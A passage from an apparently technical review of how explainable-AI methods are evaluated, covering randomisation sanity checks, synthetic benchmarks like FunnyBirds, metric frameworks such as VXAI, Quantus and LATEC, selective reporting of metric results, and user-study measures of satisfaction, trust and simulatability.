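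They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what an untrained one would respond to. In one task, each picture paired an object from one group of categories, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed similar tests with digits and added shapes.

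Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example heatmaps, a slight weakness because the dispute is about judging heatmaps by eye. Still, the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. They do not show that the method is useful for ordinary photographs of a single object. Its heatmap for such a photograph may be accurate, but it would look much the same if the network had learned nothing, so a developer looking for faults in the network would learn little from it.

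Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the comparison itself. Evaluators often use a standard measure of image similarity called SSIM. One of the factors in its formula is

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and C is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.001. Two heatmaps that share an outline might have a covariance of 0.02, which makes the factor 0.51. Two heatmaps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, which makes it 0.01. Low similarity counts as success here, so a method that returns fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, and this may explain part of their success.

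Randomising from the top also leaves part of the model's processing intact. If the lower layers discard information about the surface of a lake, changing the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for 1,000 categories remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should then also stay partly the same, but the test would penalise it for this.

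Binder and colleagues also report that Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but much better on a test that blurs the highlighted regions and measures the fall in the model's score. Five of the six authors had helped to invent LRP, so they were not neutral about which test to believe. They admit that blurring has problems, since it also gives the model unusual inputs. But their argument about noise is mathematical, so anyone can check it.

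Nobody in this dispute denies that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation changes explanations, not to rank the methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise calls the test the bare minimum. Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs, first in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other checks whether explanations become more complex once the whole network is randomised, which avoids similarity measures.

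Developers of new methods still routinely run the older version, as in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024). The results also still depend on how the heatmaps are compared. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports two kinds of correlation for the same heatmaps, and one gives a higher similarity after randomisation than the other. Passing the test rules out one serious fault, but it is no evidence that the model used the highlighted pixels.

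### Birds with removable parts

To check the highlighted pixels, an evaluator needs a picture in which they can measure what each part contributes. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated such pictures by computer for *FunnyBirds*. Each cartoon bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each part comes in several designs, which allow 2,592 combinations. They picked 50 combinations at random as the species, then generated 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

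The program can redraw the same bird without its beak, showing the background where the beak was instead of a grey patch. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from birds in half of the training set, so the networks are trained on incomplete birds as well as whole ones. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability. This deals with the out-of-distribution problem more thoroughly than deleting pixels from photographs.

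To find the true importance of a part, the evaluator removes it and records how far the network's score for the correct species falls. The evaluator then adds up the heatmap's attributions within each part and compares the two rankings:

score = ½ + ½·(rank correlation)

Suppose that removing the beak, wings, tail, eyes and feet lowers the network's score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A heatmap that ranks the wings above the beak and the feet above the eyes has a rank correlation of 0.8, so it scores 0.9. Random rankings would score 0.5 on average. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The results for four methods on three common networks show how much the choice of network matters.

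| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE (covers random areas and averages the effects) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The 0.79 for RISE is the highest of all 24 results, and it corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues say the scores may be low because the methods are bad at judging relative importance, or because one number per part is too simple a description of what the network does.

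The second possibility is the redundancy problem again. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. If the wings and the tail are redundant, both get a "true" importance near zero, even when the birds are drawn cleanly.

The overall scores in *FunnyBirds* also need careful interpretation. LIME's overall score on VGG16 is low (0.30) because two of the three components of that score require degrees of importance, and the version of LIME that Hesse and colleagues tested only marks areas as important or unimportant. It scores 0 on both of those components and 0.91 on the third.

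### The truth about the data and the truth about the model

Hesse and colleagues know exactly which parts define each species, but that knowledge isn't enough to check whether an explanation of a network's decision is correct. Suppose that one species is the only one with its combination of beak and tail, and also the only one with its combination of wings and feet. A network can recognize it from either pair, and the species' definition doesn't show which pair the network learned to use.

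One of the measures in *FunnyBirds* has this problem. It checks how many parts of a sufficient set the explanation includes, and if there are several such sets, it uses the one that gives the highest score. An explanation that names the beak and tail would therefore get full marks even if the network had relied entirely on the wings and feet. Hesse and colleagues apply the measure only to correctly classified birds, which means the network probably used some sufficient set but doesn't show which one.

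Evaluators can narrow the gap by designing the task so that only one route leads to the right answer, as Yona and Greenfeld tried to do with their paired objects. This works only to the extent that the trained model succeeds at the task. Their network for paired objects was about 77% accurate, so it could have relied partly on other routes. Evaluators can also write the model's rules by hand instead of training it. They then know its reasoning completely, but they cannot test methods that need a neural network's gradients, and hand-written rules may be easier to explain than learned ones.

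The remaining way is to intervene on the trained model, as in the test that removes one part at a time. If the network ignores the tail and recognizes the species by its wings, removing the tail will have no effect, and the answer key will record that. The answer key will be correct even if the network learned something its designers did not intend, such as relying on a background object, provided the evaluator thought to remove that object.

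### A framework for pictures, curves and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this approach to other kinds of data. They distinguish explicitly between truth about the process that generated the data and truth about the model, and choose the second. In each case, they generate artificial data, train a model, alter one component of an input, and define its true importance as

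g = f(x) − f(x with the component altered)

where f(x) is the model's output for the original input.

| Data | What the framework generates | How it alters a component | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Black-and-white shapes of the cartoon birds | Erases one body part | 0.89 |
| Curves | The distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline, up to 1,251 points | Erases one body part and traces the outline again | 0.63 |
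| Tables | Three numbers from 0 to 1 with a yes/no label | Lowers one number by 0.01 | 0.98 |

The F1 score combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect. The model for curves is fairly poor, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this does not invalidate the answer key, which describes what the model does and not what it ought to do. Three of the 50 species had to go because they were indistinguishable from others without colour. For the tables, the label is "yes" when

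0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The researchers tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. Their main score, SIM, takes the smaller of each component's true and estimated importance and adds these up. If both lists of importances sum to 1, a perfect match scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0.

| Method | Silhouettes | Curves | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
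| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT (compares the network's signals with those for a blank input) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by sampling) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE (derives rules from similar inputs) | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, window version (Shapley values for stretches of a curve) | – | 0.424 | – |
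| T-SHAP, ROI version | – | 0.386 | – |

Scores for silhouettes vary widely between pictures. Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.430, which is close to the maximum possible for a score between 0 and 1 with its average. It must have done very well on some pictures and failed almost completely on others. The standard deviation printed for KernelSHAP is 1.210, which is impossible for such a score. The same figure is printed as KernelSHAP's standard deviation on another measure, so it is probably a copying error.

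On silhouettes, LIME ranks last by SIM but first by a measure of how well a heatmap separates important pixels from random ones. On that measure, LIME scores 0.932 and gradients score 0.500, which is chance level. LIME and KernelSHAP began with a program that divides each picture into regions, which separated the bird from the background. This made it easy for them to find the bird, but they were not good at finding the part of the bird that mattered.

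Gradients scored highest on tables, at 0.980, probably largely because of how the test defines the truth. The test lowers a number by 0.01 and records the change, which is almost how one would calculate a gradient by hand. One could have predicted this result from Yeh and colleagues' proof that gradients are the best attribution for very small changes. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP instead compared the input with zeros, so they measured the effect of a different change.

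We can see how far apart the two answers can be by applying the formula behind the labels to the input (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). For simplicity, we treat the left-hand side of the formula as the model's output.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the number drops by 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0035 | 0.0018 |
| Fall in output when the number drops to 0 | 0.494 | 0.113 | 0.057 |

The first number contributes by far the most to the total, but a small change to it has the least effect because the sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9. Scaling both rows to sum to 1 gives a SIM of only 0.45 between them, even though neither contains an error. The scores of about 0.6 for the methods that compare with zero may therefore reflect a difference in what is being measured as much as any inaccuracy. For a refused loan applicant, one measure would show what a slightly higher income would do, and the other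 would show how much her income contributed in total.

### From artificial cases to real ones

Hesse and colleagues compare their birds to a controlled laboratory experiment and recommend additional tests on natural images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also describe artificial tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Some evidence suggests that results carry over. When Hesse and colleagues used textured birds and real photographs as backgrounds, their results changed little. They also examined ProtoPNet, a network that justifies its answers by pointing to similar patches in its training pictures. Only 510 of 1,000 patches showed the same body part as the training patch they supposedly resembled, and an earlier study with human participants had reached a similar conclusion.

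The rankings of methods are less likely to transfer. In the *FunnyBirds* table, Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients on two networks and loses on the third, although the birds are the same. Settings also changed between data types in the 2026 framework. KernelSHAP worked with pre-cut regions in silhouettes but treated each of up to 1,251 points on a curve as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that this contributed to its score of 0.007. Their result is a reason to avoid that set-up for curves, but it is weak evidence about how KernelSHAP would perform on a bank form with twenty entries.

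Real data also lack the properties that made the answer keys possible. An evaluator can erase a cartoon bird's beak and know exactly what the picture would have looked like without it, but nobody knows what an applicant's file would have looked like without her credit history, because her income, savings and debts might have differed too. The bird networks also trained on incomplete birds, which may have taught them to treat the parts more independently than an ordinary network would. If so, their behaviour is easier to describe with one number per part, and methods that do well on them could do worse on a bank's model.

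Failing a test with known answers is therefore better evidence of how a method will perform on real tasks than passing one. If a method cannot find the important part of a cartoon bird when the network has only five parts to use, there is little reason to trust it on an X-ray. Before rejecting the method, an evaluator should check that it was designed to answer the same question the test asks.

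## Evaluation frameworks and the reliability of their metrics

An evaluator checking the explanations for a bank's lending model has no known correct explanations to compare them with, so they have to be scored in other ways, and there are hundreds of metrics to choose from. An evaluation framework helps evaluators choose by listing the qualities an explanation should have and matching each with suitable tests. A single metric might show, for example, that a refusal letter names the factors that affected the applicant's score, but not that the letter would name the same factors if the bank ran its explanation method again.

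### Seven qualities and 41 groups of metrics

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues also presents a framework called VXAI. They assessed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. Many of the 400 or more metrics in these papers differed only in their settings or data, so the reviewers sorted them into 41 groups. They classified each group by the quality it measures, the type of explanation it suits, and how much the evaluator has to interfere with the data or the model.

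The table gives the seven qualities. The last column shows the nearest counterparts in Co-12, a list of twelve qualities that Nauta and colleagues published in 2023.

| Quality | What it requires | One way to measure it | Nearest in Co-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short | Count the features it includes | Compactness, covariate complexity |
| Plausibility | It fits what people expect | Measure its overlap with the parts that people marked as important | Coherence, contrastivity |
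| Coverage | Every case gets an explanation | Calculate the share of inputs for which the method returns one | None |
| Fidelity | It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Remove the top-ranked features and record the fall in the model's score | Correctness, completeness |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations | Change the input slightly and compare the explanations | Continuity |
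| Consistency | The same case always gets the same explanation | Repeat the method with new random numbers and compare | Consistency |
| Efficiency | The method is quick and works on many models | Time it | None |

VXAI has five levels of interference. At the first, the evaluator looks only at the explanation and the input, for example by counting features. At the second, the evaluator also observes the model's outputs. Each of these levels contains 13 groups of metrics. The third level has seven groups, which require changes to the input, and the fourth has six, which require changes to the model, such as retraining it or randomising its weights. The two groups at the fifth level need a special set-up with known answers, like the cartoon birds. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that only the first three levels assess explanations where people use them. A bank that has already chosen its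 model would therefore learn more from changing applicants' entries than from retraining the model. Tests that retrain the model are more useful to researchers who want to judge a method in general.

Eighteen groups of metrics measure fidelity directly, but only two measure consistency. Twenty-five groups suit feature attributions, but the review found published support for using only two on explanations in ordinary language. If a letter only uses a template to put attributions into words, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend evaluating the attributions rather than the letter.

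Plausibility fits awkwardly among the seven qualities because a faithful heatmap of a flawed model will score badly against the regions that people marked, as Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge. This does little harm when plausibility is reported separately, but an average of all seven qualities would reward a method for hiding a model's faults.

### What other lists include

Co-12 covers more of the interaction between an explanation and its user than VXAI does. It includes four qualities that VXAI omits: composition (the explanation's format), confidence (whether it includes probability information), context (its relevance to a particular user) and controllability (how far the user can interact with it). Dembinsky and colleagues left out context because it is too subjective for a formula, and controllability because measuring it requires users. These reasons are sensible for a review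 of automatic metrics, but they mean that an explanation could score well on all seven VXAI qualities and still give its user nothing useful.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), and the people who receive them should be able to understand them (meaningful). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

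The last principle, which has no equivalent in VXAI, concerns the AI system more than its explanations. Under it, the system should detect cases it can't handle reliably, so that a person can decide them. If an applicant's record is unlike anything in the training data, for example, the model's score may be worthless, even if the explanation faithfully describes how the model reached it.

NIST's principles set aims but no thresholds for meeting them. Two auditors testing the same letter for explanation accuracy could choose different measures and reach opposite verdicts. VXAI supplies measures but doesn't solve this problem, because Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods*, a 2025 survey, found no agreed formal definitions even for basic properties such as soundness and stability,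 and proposed its own.

### What Quantus and OpenXAI compute

Toolkits turn these lists into code. Quantus, a free library, takes a model, some inputs and their explanations, and returns scores. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in Quantus as its developers described it in 2023, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) puts the number at over 30. Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories. Faithfulness, robustness, complexity and localisation roughly match VXAI's fidelity, continuity, parsimony and plausibility. A localisation metric might check whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls on the object the model named. The randomisation category includes the test that replaces a model's weights, and the axiomatic category checks formal rules, such as whether the attributions add up to the output they are supposed to explain.

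One of the robustness metrics, the local Lipschitz estimate, looks for the largest value of

(change in the explanation) / (change in the input)

among inputs close to the original. Suppose savings run on a scale from 0 to 1. If raising them by 0.01 shifts the attributions by 0.05, the ratio is 5. Lower is better, although a method that returned the same explanation for everyone would get a perfect 0.

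Agarwal and colleagues released OpenXAI, a narrower framework, in 2022. Dembinsky and colleagues list 11 metrics for it, which measure the faithfulness and stability of feature attributions. Some compare an explanation with the coefficients of a model whose formula is simple enough to serve as the correct explanation.

A shared toolkit removes one source of confusion because teams that use it run the same code, but they still have to choose the settings, such as the colour that replaces a deleted pixel. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, argue that this freedom lets people adjust an evaluation until it gives the result they want, and that researchers have made little effort to agree on what the settings should be. They call for better metrics and report no experiments of their own, but the experiments described below support them on this point.

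### Testing the metrics

Meta-evaluation tests whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers often have to assess questionnaires about things they cannot observe directly. A metric is valid if it measures the right thing and reliable if its results are consistent. Validity is hard to check without correct explanations to compare with, but an evaluator can still check reliability and reject an unreliable metric, because a valid metric must also be reliable.

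Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on small photographs in ten categories and made heatmaps with four explanation methods and, for comparison, an edge detector. One kind of metric replaced pixels in order of their attribution and averaged the fall in the network's score. Another replaced one pixel at a time and calculated the correlation between the attributions and the changes in score. They ran each metric with average-colour and with random-colour replacements.

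They first checked whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. The statistic for this is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every photograph, and 0 means the rankings are random. If the rankings differ 80% as much as they would by chance, alpha is 0.2. Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across photographs, and whether different metrics give consistent scores to the same heatmaps.

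The researchers concluded that the metrics can be statistically unreliable for individual heatmaps, that details of the calculation significantly affect the results, and that the metrics do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. The experiment used only one network and small images, so it cannot show how common these problems are. The finding about individual heatmaps is still important because averaging over thousands of images can produce a stable ranking of methods even when the ranking for any one image is close to random. A refused applicant receives only one explanation, and a good average score for the method doesn't show whether that explanation is accurate.

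Because two sound metrics can disagree, another approach is to test each metric separately. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called MetaQuantus, which adds noise to the input or to the network's weights. The metric's scores should stay about the same if the noise is too slight to change the predicted category, and get worse if it is severe enough to change it.

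MetaQuantus records the outcome as four numbers between 0 and 1 and averages them. Two of the numbers use the p-value from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the noise. The p-value is high when the two sets of scores are similar. The table gives ImageNet results, with noise added to the weights, for the faithfulness metrics pixel flipping, which deletes pixels in ranked order, and faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of pixels. The last column gives the calculated result for a metric that returns random numbers.

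| | Pixel flipping | Faithfulness correlation | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise: average p-value | 0.515 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| Slight noise: share of ranks unchanged | 0.719 | 0.329 | 0.33 |
| Severe noise: 1 minus average p-value | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| Severe noise: share of scores that got worse | 0.863 | 0.546 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.490 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation ranked explanation methods barely more consistently than random numbers would. The experiment ranked three methods, so chance alone would leave a third of the ranks unchanged, and about a third stayed the same after noise too slight to alter the prediction. The metric picks its sets of pixels at random, so using more sets might make it more stable.

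The last column also shows that the scale is misleading. Hedström and colleagues note that no metric reached the ideal score of 1. But a metric whose scores fluctuate at random, without drifting up or down, would get an average p-value of about 0.5 in the first row however good it was, which would limit its total to about 0.875. Pixel flipping therefore did better than its 0.774 suggests. Two of the six researchers, Samek and Lapuschkin, helped introduce pixel flipping in 2015. The gap between the two metrics is large, and other people can check the result because the code is public.

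It is also debatable whether severe noise should always make a score worse. When the noise is in the weights, the explanation method explains the damaged network, and it might do so just as faithfully as before. The expectation makes less sense for complexity metrics, since damage to the network doesn't necessarily make its explanations longer. Slight noise left every rank unchanged for one such metric, but severe noise in the weights worsened only 12% of its scores. MetaQuantus counts this as a fault, although the metric may have measured length correctly.

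A more direct check is whether a metric scores a good explanation above a random one. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues that compares metrics by how often they do this. Metrics can fail this check badly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a metric for language models' written reasoning tended to score unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. The check requires knowing which explanation is good, so it depends on human labels or test cases built with known answers.

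Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that several meta-evaluations of different sets of metrics agree that many widely used metrics are unreliable and behave inconsistently across experiments. They attribute this to the lack of an external reference, and compare it to evaluating data clustering when the correct clusters are unknown.

### How to come first

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined disagreement on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points that trace an object's surface). It uses nine datasets, with three networks for each. This required 326,790 heatmaps and 378,000 scores. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity.

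For each method, they tested whether the metrics' rankings varied less than random rankings would. On photographs, KernelSHAP's rankings were mostly consistent across metrics, and low for faithfulness. For four other methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT, the rankings varied significantly less than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Random rankings would pass this test about 10% of the time.

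This disagreement leaves a developer with a lot of choice. LRP attention explains transformers, a common type of neural network, by combining their attention weights with the older LRP method. The table shows how LATEC ranked both methods, out of 17, for faithfulness on photographs.

| Metric | What it does | LRP attention | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Deletes pixels in ranked order | 1 | 14 |
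| Region perturbation | Deletes square regions in ranked order | 1 | 15 |
| ROAD | Deletes pixels in ranked order and fills the gaps from their neighbours | 1 | 16 |
| IROF | Deletes whole segments of the picture | 16 | 11 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replaces random sets of pixels | 16 | 12 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether pictures with similar explanations get the same label | 17 | 1 |

(The sufficiency metric here is not the one that DeYoung and colleagues defined for rationales, despite the name.)

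The developer of LRP attention could report only the first three rows and claim first place on three established metrics. Every number would be correct, and using several metrics would make the evaluation look thorough. But readers would not learn that the method came last or next to last on three other metrics and between 4th and 10th on the remaining five faithfulness metrics. The developer of LRP could make a similar but weaker case by reporting only sufficiency, where LRP came first, and omitting the other ten metrics, where it ranked 11th or lower.

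A method can rank highly on at least one metric by chance, without anyone cheating. If 11 metrics ranked 17 methods independently and at random, any given method would have a 49% chance of coming first at least once and an 88% chance of reaching the top three at least once. Real metrics overlap, so the true chances are lower, but a developer who tries them all will usually find a favorable result to report.

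Klein and colleagues had no stake in LRP attention's success, but its ranks should be read with caution too, because the method works on only one of the three networks used for each dataset. Its results therefore come from fewer cases than those of most rivals. Klein and colleagues also found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or robustness from SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which both combine noisy copies of an image. This casts doubt on the technique, which did best in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test.

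A check that looks only for disagreement between metrics would have passed the three complexity metrics, which hardly ever disagreed. But their rankings looked wrong to Klein and colleagues, who noticed that all three treat each pixel separately. A heatmap with 100 bright pixels scattered over the picture therefore counts as simpler than one with a single bright patch of 400 pixels, although most people would find the patch easier to read.

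### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy for selective reporting is to choose the metrics before anyone sees the results. Tomsett and colleagues found that a metric's settings can change the outcome, so these also have to be chosen in advance. An outside evaluator can impose such a rule more credibly than a developer, who could run the tests privately first.

If the metrics are fixed in advance, developers can build methods to score well on them. Dembinsky and colleagues note that many counterfactual methods already search for explanations that do well on the measures evaluators later use. Shanklin and colleagues describe DeepFaith, which combines ten faithfulness metrics to train an explanation method. A high score on any of those ten is weak evidence for a method trained to do well on them. An evaluator could deal with this by keeping one or two metrics secret until developers have submitted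 their methods.

Reporting several metrics makes it harder to hide a bad result, but only if the metrics differ enough. The first three rows of the LRP attention table come from closely related metrics, so their agreement adds little evidence. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) observed that researchers knew very little about which metrics within a family are redundant, and tried to identify a few that could represent the rest.

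Using several metrics produces several rankings, but readers usually want one. For each metric, Klein and colleagues take a method's median score for each network and dataset, average these medians, and rank the methods. They then report each method's average rank and its spread. The spread is the most useful part, since it identifies methods like LRP attention whose rank varies widely between metrics. The average rank is harder to interpret, because three variants of pixel deletion together count three times as much as a metric that has no similar variants.

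Other researchers combine the scores themselves, and their choice of formula can change which method ranks highest. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.1 for continuity, and another scores 0.45 for both. The first has the higher ordinary average, 0.50 against 0.45. The second has the higher harmonic mean, 0.45 against 0.18, because low values reduce a harmonic mean more. Dembinsky and colleagues found both weighted sums and harmonic means in use and no consensus on how to combine metrics.

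Choosing metrics according to how the explanation will be used avoids some of these problems, because it removes irrelevant metrics before anyone averages the scores. Shanklin and colleagues put this step before any test of reliability, since a perfectly reliable metric can still test a claim that the explanation's readers don't care about. Dembinsky and colleagues offer more practical advice, recommending that an evaluator identify the type of explanation, decide which qualities matter for the purpose, and then pick several complementary metrics with different but reasonable settings. When in doubt, they put fidelity first.

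The three approaches work best together. A bank's auditor could choose metrics that match the claims in a refusal letter, drop any that respond to slight noise, as faithfulness correlation did, and commit to the rest in writing. Choosing the metrics takes judgement, and a vendor could argue for ones that suit its product, but it would have to do so before seeing the scores.

Seth and Sankarapu want researchers, companies and regulators to agree on common standards for fields such as finance and healthcare, partly because the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent. Work in 2026 has provided some of what these standards need. VXAI offers a shared vocabulary, and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* adapts Co-12 to explanations of why a model is uncertain. Dembinsky and colleagues still list thresholds as an open question, along with how metrics agree or conflict in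 practice.

A standard for procedure looks more achievable than a standard for results. It could specify how to replace deleted features, how many times to repeat a test, and that every report must include a random explanation for comparison, which Dembinsky and colleagues already recommend. A universal pass mark would be harder to defend. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how far the model's score falls, so it cannot exceed the score's starting value. If the pass mark were 0.5, no explanation could pass for a model that gave its answer a probability of 0.4, however accurate the explanation.

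## Measuring whether explanations help people

A refusal letter can list exactly the factors that lowered an applicant's score and still leave her unsure what to do about them. Automatic metrics cannot detect this because they are computed without anyone reading the letter. Evaluators who want to know whether explanations help have to give them to people and measure what the readers understand, how much they trust the system, or how many decisions they get right. These measures often disagree, and the easiest ones to collect can be poor predictors of the others.

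### Six things to measure

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed six things to measure, and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) revised the details. DARPA funded the work, and some teams in its explainable AI programme used the measures. The measures are based on the theory that good explanations satisfy users and help them form an accurate mental model, which is a person's understanding of how the AI works and when it fails. In this theory, a better mental model leads to better results through appropriate reliance, meaning that users follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

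| Measure | Who provides it | When | Sample item or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the explanation | Researchers who did not build the system | Before use, without a particular user in mind | Is the explanation sufficiently complete? (yes or no) |
| Satisfaction | Users | After working with the system and its explanations | This explanation has sufficient detail (1 to 5) |
| Mental model | Users | During the task or just after it | Predict what the AI will do and say why |
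| Curiosity | Users | Whenever they ask for an explanation | I want to know why the AI did not decide otherwise (tick if true) |
| Trust and reliance | Users | Several times during the work and at the end | I am wary of the tool (1 to 5) |
| Joint performance | Users and the AI together | During the task | Number of cases they complete successfully in a set time |

The measures of goodness and satisfaction use almost the same seven questions but put them to different people, because an explanation that looks complete to a researcher may not satisfy someone with a task to do.

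The evidence for the satisfaction scale is thin. At a DARPA-sponsored meeting, 35 people, most of them researchers, rated how essential each draft question was. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate explanations of familiar technology, such as how cruise control works. Explanations that experts had written as good examples averaged 42.75 points, and deliberately bad ones averaged 30.00. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, which is unsurprising with eight people. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but the bad explanations had obvious faults. They were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. People using the scale may still give high marks to a fluent explanation that is wrong. The 2023 version warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is patchy or flawed.

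Mental models are harder to measure because the evaluator has to get people to express them. *Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven ways to do this, including asking people to think aloud, draw a diagram, or find the errors in a faulty explanation. The evaluator can compare a user's account with an expert's. For example, the expert's explanation of cruise control breaks down into six statements, one of which is that a magnet sits on the drive shaft. A user who makes three of the six has perhaps half the expert's understanding. Hoffman's team recommends using at least two methods because an earlier study found that people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better.

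No curiosity score is clearly good, because users may stop asking when an explanation has answered their questions or when it has overwhelmed them with detail. The checklist is probably more useful to designers than to evaluators, since it records what users still want to know.

A high trust score is not necessarily good either. One of the eight statements on the trust scale is that users can count on the tool to be correct all the time. If the tool is right 75% of the time, anyone who strongly agrees is mistaken. Trust scores therefore mean little until the evaluator compares them with the tool's accuracy. Studies have also typically measured trust only once, at the end, so they cannot show how it changed after the tool made an error.

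Joint performance is the most direct measure of the six. An evaluator can compare users' results with those achieved under current practice, or with those from the same system with its explanations switched off. Hoffman's team also suggests that the most powerful test of performance may be how readily people adopt the system. This is doubtful, because the team also notes in that article that many users will adopt a system whose explanations are shallow.

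### The Explanation Scorecard

An overlapping team proposed a quicker check, the Explanation Scorecard, in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023). Researchers rate how much material the explanations give people for working out how the AI behaves, without questioning any users. The government evaluator in DARPA's programme used a different instrument with a similar name, the Explanation Scoring System. The examples in the last column apply the Scorecard's seven levels to a lending model.

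| Level | What the system provides | Example for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | A list of factors, such as savings and credit history |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Approved applicants who repaid |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Approved applicants who defaulted |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | The rule that turns an application into a score |
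| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | A note that the model overrates people with several new accounts |
| 6. Exploration | What would change the outcome | A form for altering the savings figure and rerunning the model |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way for users to correct the system | A button for marking an explanation as wrong, so that later ones improve |

A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips the levels below. Three researchers used the Scorecard on 34 systems described in 33 articles. The first two raters initially agreed on only about half of the scores. The team discussed the disagreements and rewrote some of the definitions until all three agreed on everything, so their final agreement does not show that other people would give the same scores. The individual scores put nine systems at Level 1, twelve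 at Level 6, two at Level 7 and none at Level 5. (The article's conclusion says that 11 reached the top two levels, but the listed scores add up to 14.)

Developers can use the Scorecard to see what their explanations lack, but not whether the explanations work. A counterfactual gets Level 6 even if it is false or nobody understands it. The article leaves open whether higher levels give users better mental models or affect their trust.

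### Predicting the model and relying on it

In a simulatability test, the evaluator compares how well people predict the model's output with and without explanations. If loan officers correctly predict 12 of a model's 20 decisions without explanations and 15 with them, the explanations have raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The evaluator also needs to know what score someone could get without understanding the model. If the model refused 15 of the 20 applicants, an officer who answered "refuse" every time would also get 15 right.

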